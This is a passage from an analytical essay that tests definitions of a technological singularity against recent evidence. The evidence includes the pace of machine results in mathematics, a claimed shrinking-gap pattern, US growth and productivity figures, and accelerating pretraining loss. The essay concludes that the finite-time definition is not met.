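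Outside mathematics, people who build these systems still describe superintelligence as something yet to come. In May, Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in *Import AI 458* that we "might soon" be able to build an AI that can develop its own successor. In November, *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) described four routes to superintelligence, including bigger models and better teamwork between agents, and treated all four as still to come.

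This definition is partly met, because machines have probably overtaken the best people in mathematics but not in nearly all fields. Mathematics suits machines unusually well, since a program can check every step. The verdict would change if machines did as well at work with no answer to check, such as running a hospital or negotiating a treaty. Someone who also requires Self-improvement would want to see a machine design its successor without people choosing the goals.

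### Heading for infinity

Woit's post also contains an argument for the Finite-time definition. He noticed that the gaps between the big mathematical results were shrinking, which "sure looks like a singular pattern". His list has results on 20 November and on 4, 6 and 7 December, so the gaps are 14 days, 2 days and 1 day. If each later gap were half the previous one, infinitely many results would arrive by 8 December, the day he wrote the post.

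Three gaps are very little evidence, and people choose when to announce things. The list also leaves out the VP ≠ VNP proof of 23 November. Adding it makes the gaps 3, 11, 2 and 1, which breaks the pattern.

Economic growth shows less sign of a singularity. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). That is fast for a rich country, but the United States has had many faster quarters, and Nordhaus's threshold was 20%. Output per hour of work, which should jump if machines are taking over production, was only 2.1% higher than a year before (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*).

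The best evidence of acceleration comes from inside the AI companies. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. OpenAI published its own record in November, and METR calculated from it, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Loss can't go below zero, and it will probably stop well above that, because nobody can predict every word that people write. The fall therefore has to slow down or stop eventually. Dividing 1 by the distance to the floor could still produce an infinity, but this is the same trick Hutter used with his chess program, and the infinity would reflect the choice of scale more than any change in the model.

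The Finite-time definition is not met. Even the fall in loss gives only two speeds, one before 2026 and one since, which is too few to tell a single jump from the start of a steady acceleration. To change the verdict, the percentage growth rate of some quantity people have good reason to care about would have to keep rising through several doublings, with each round of improvement taking less time than the last.
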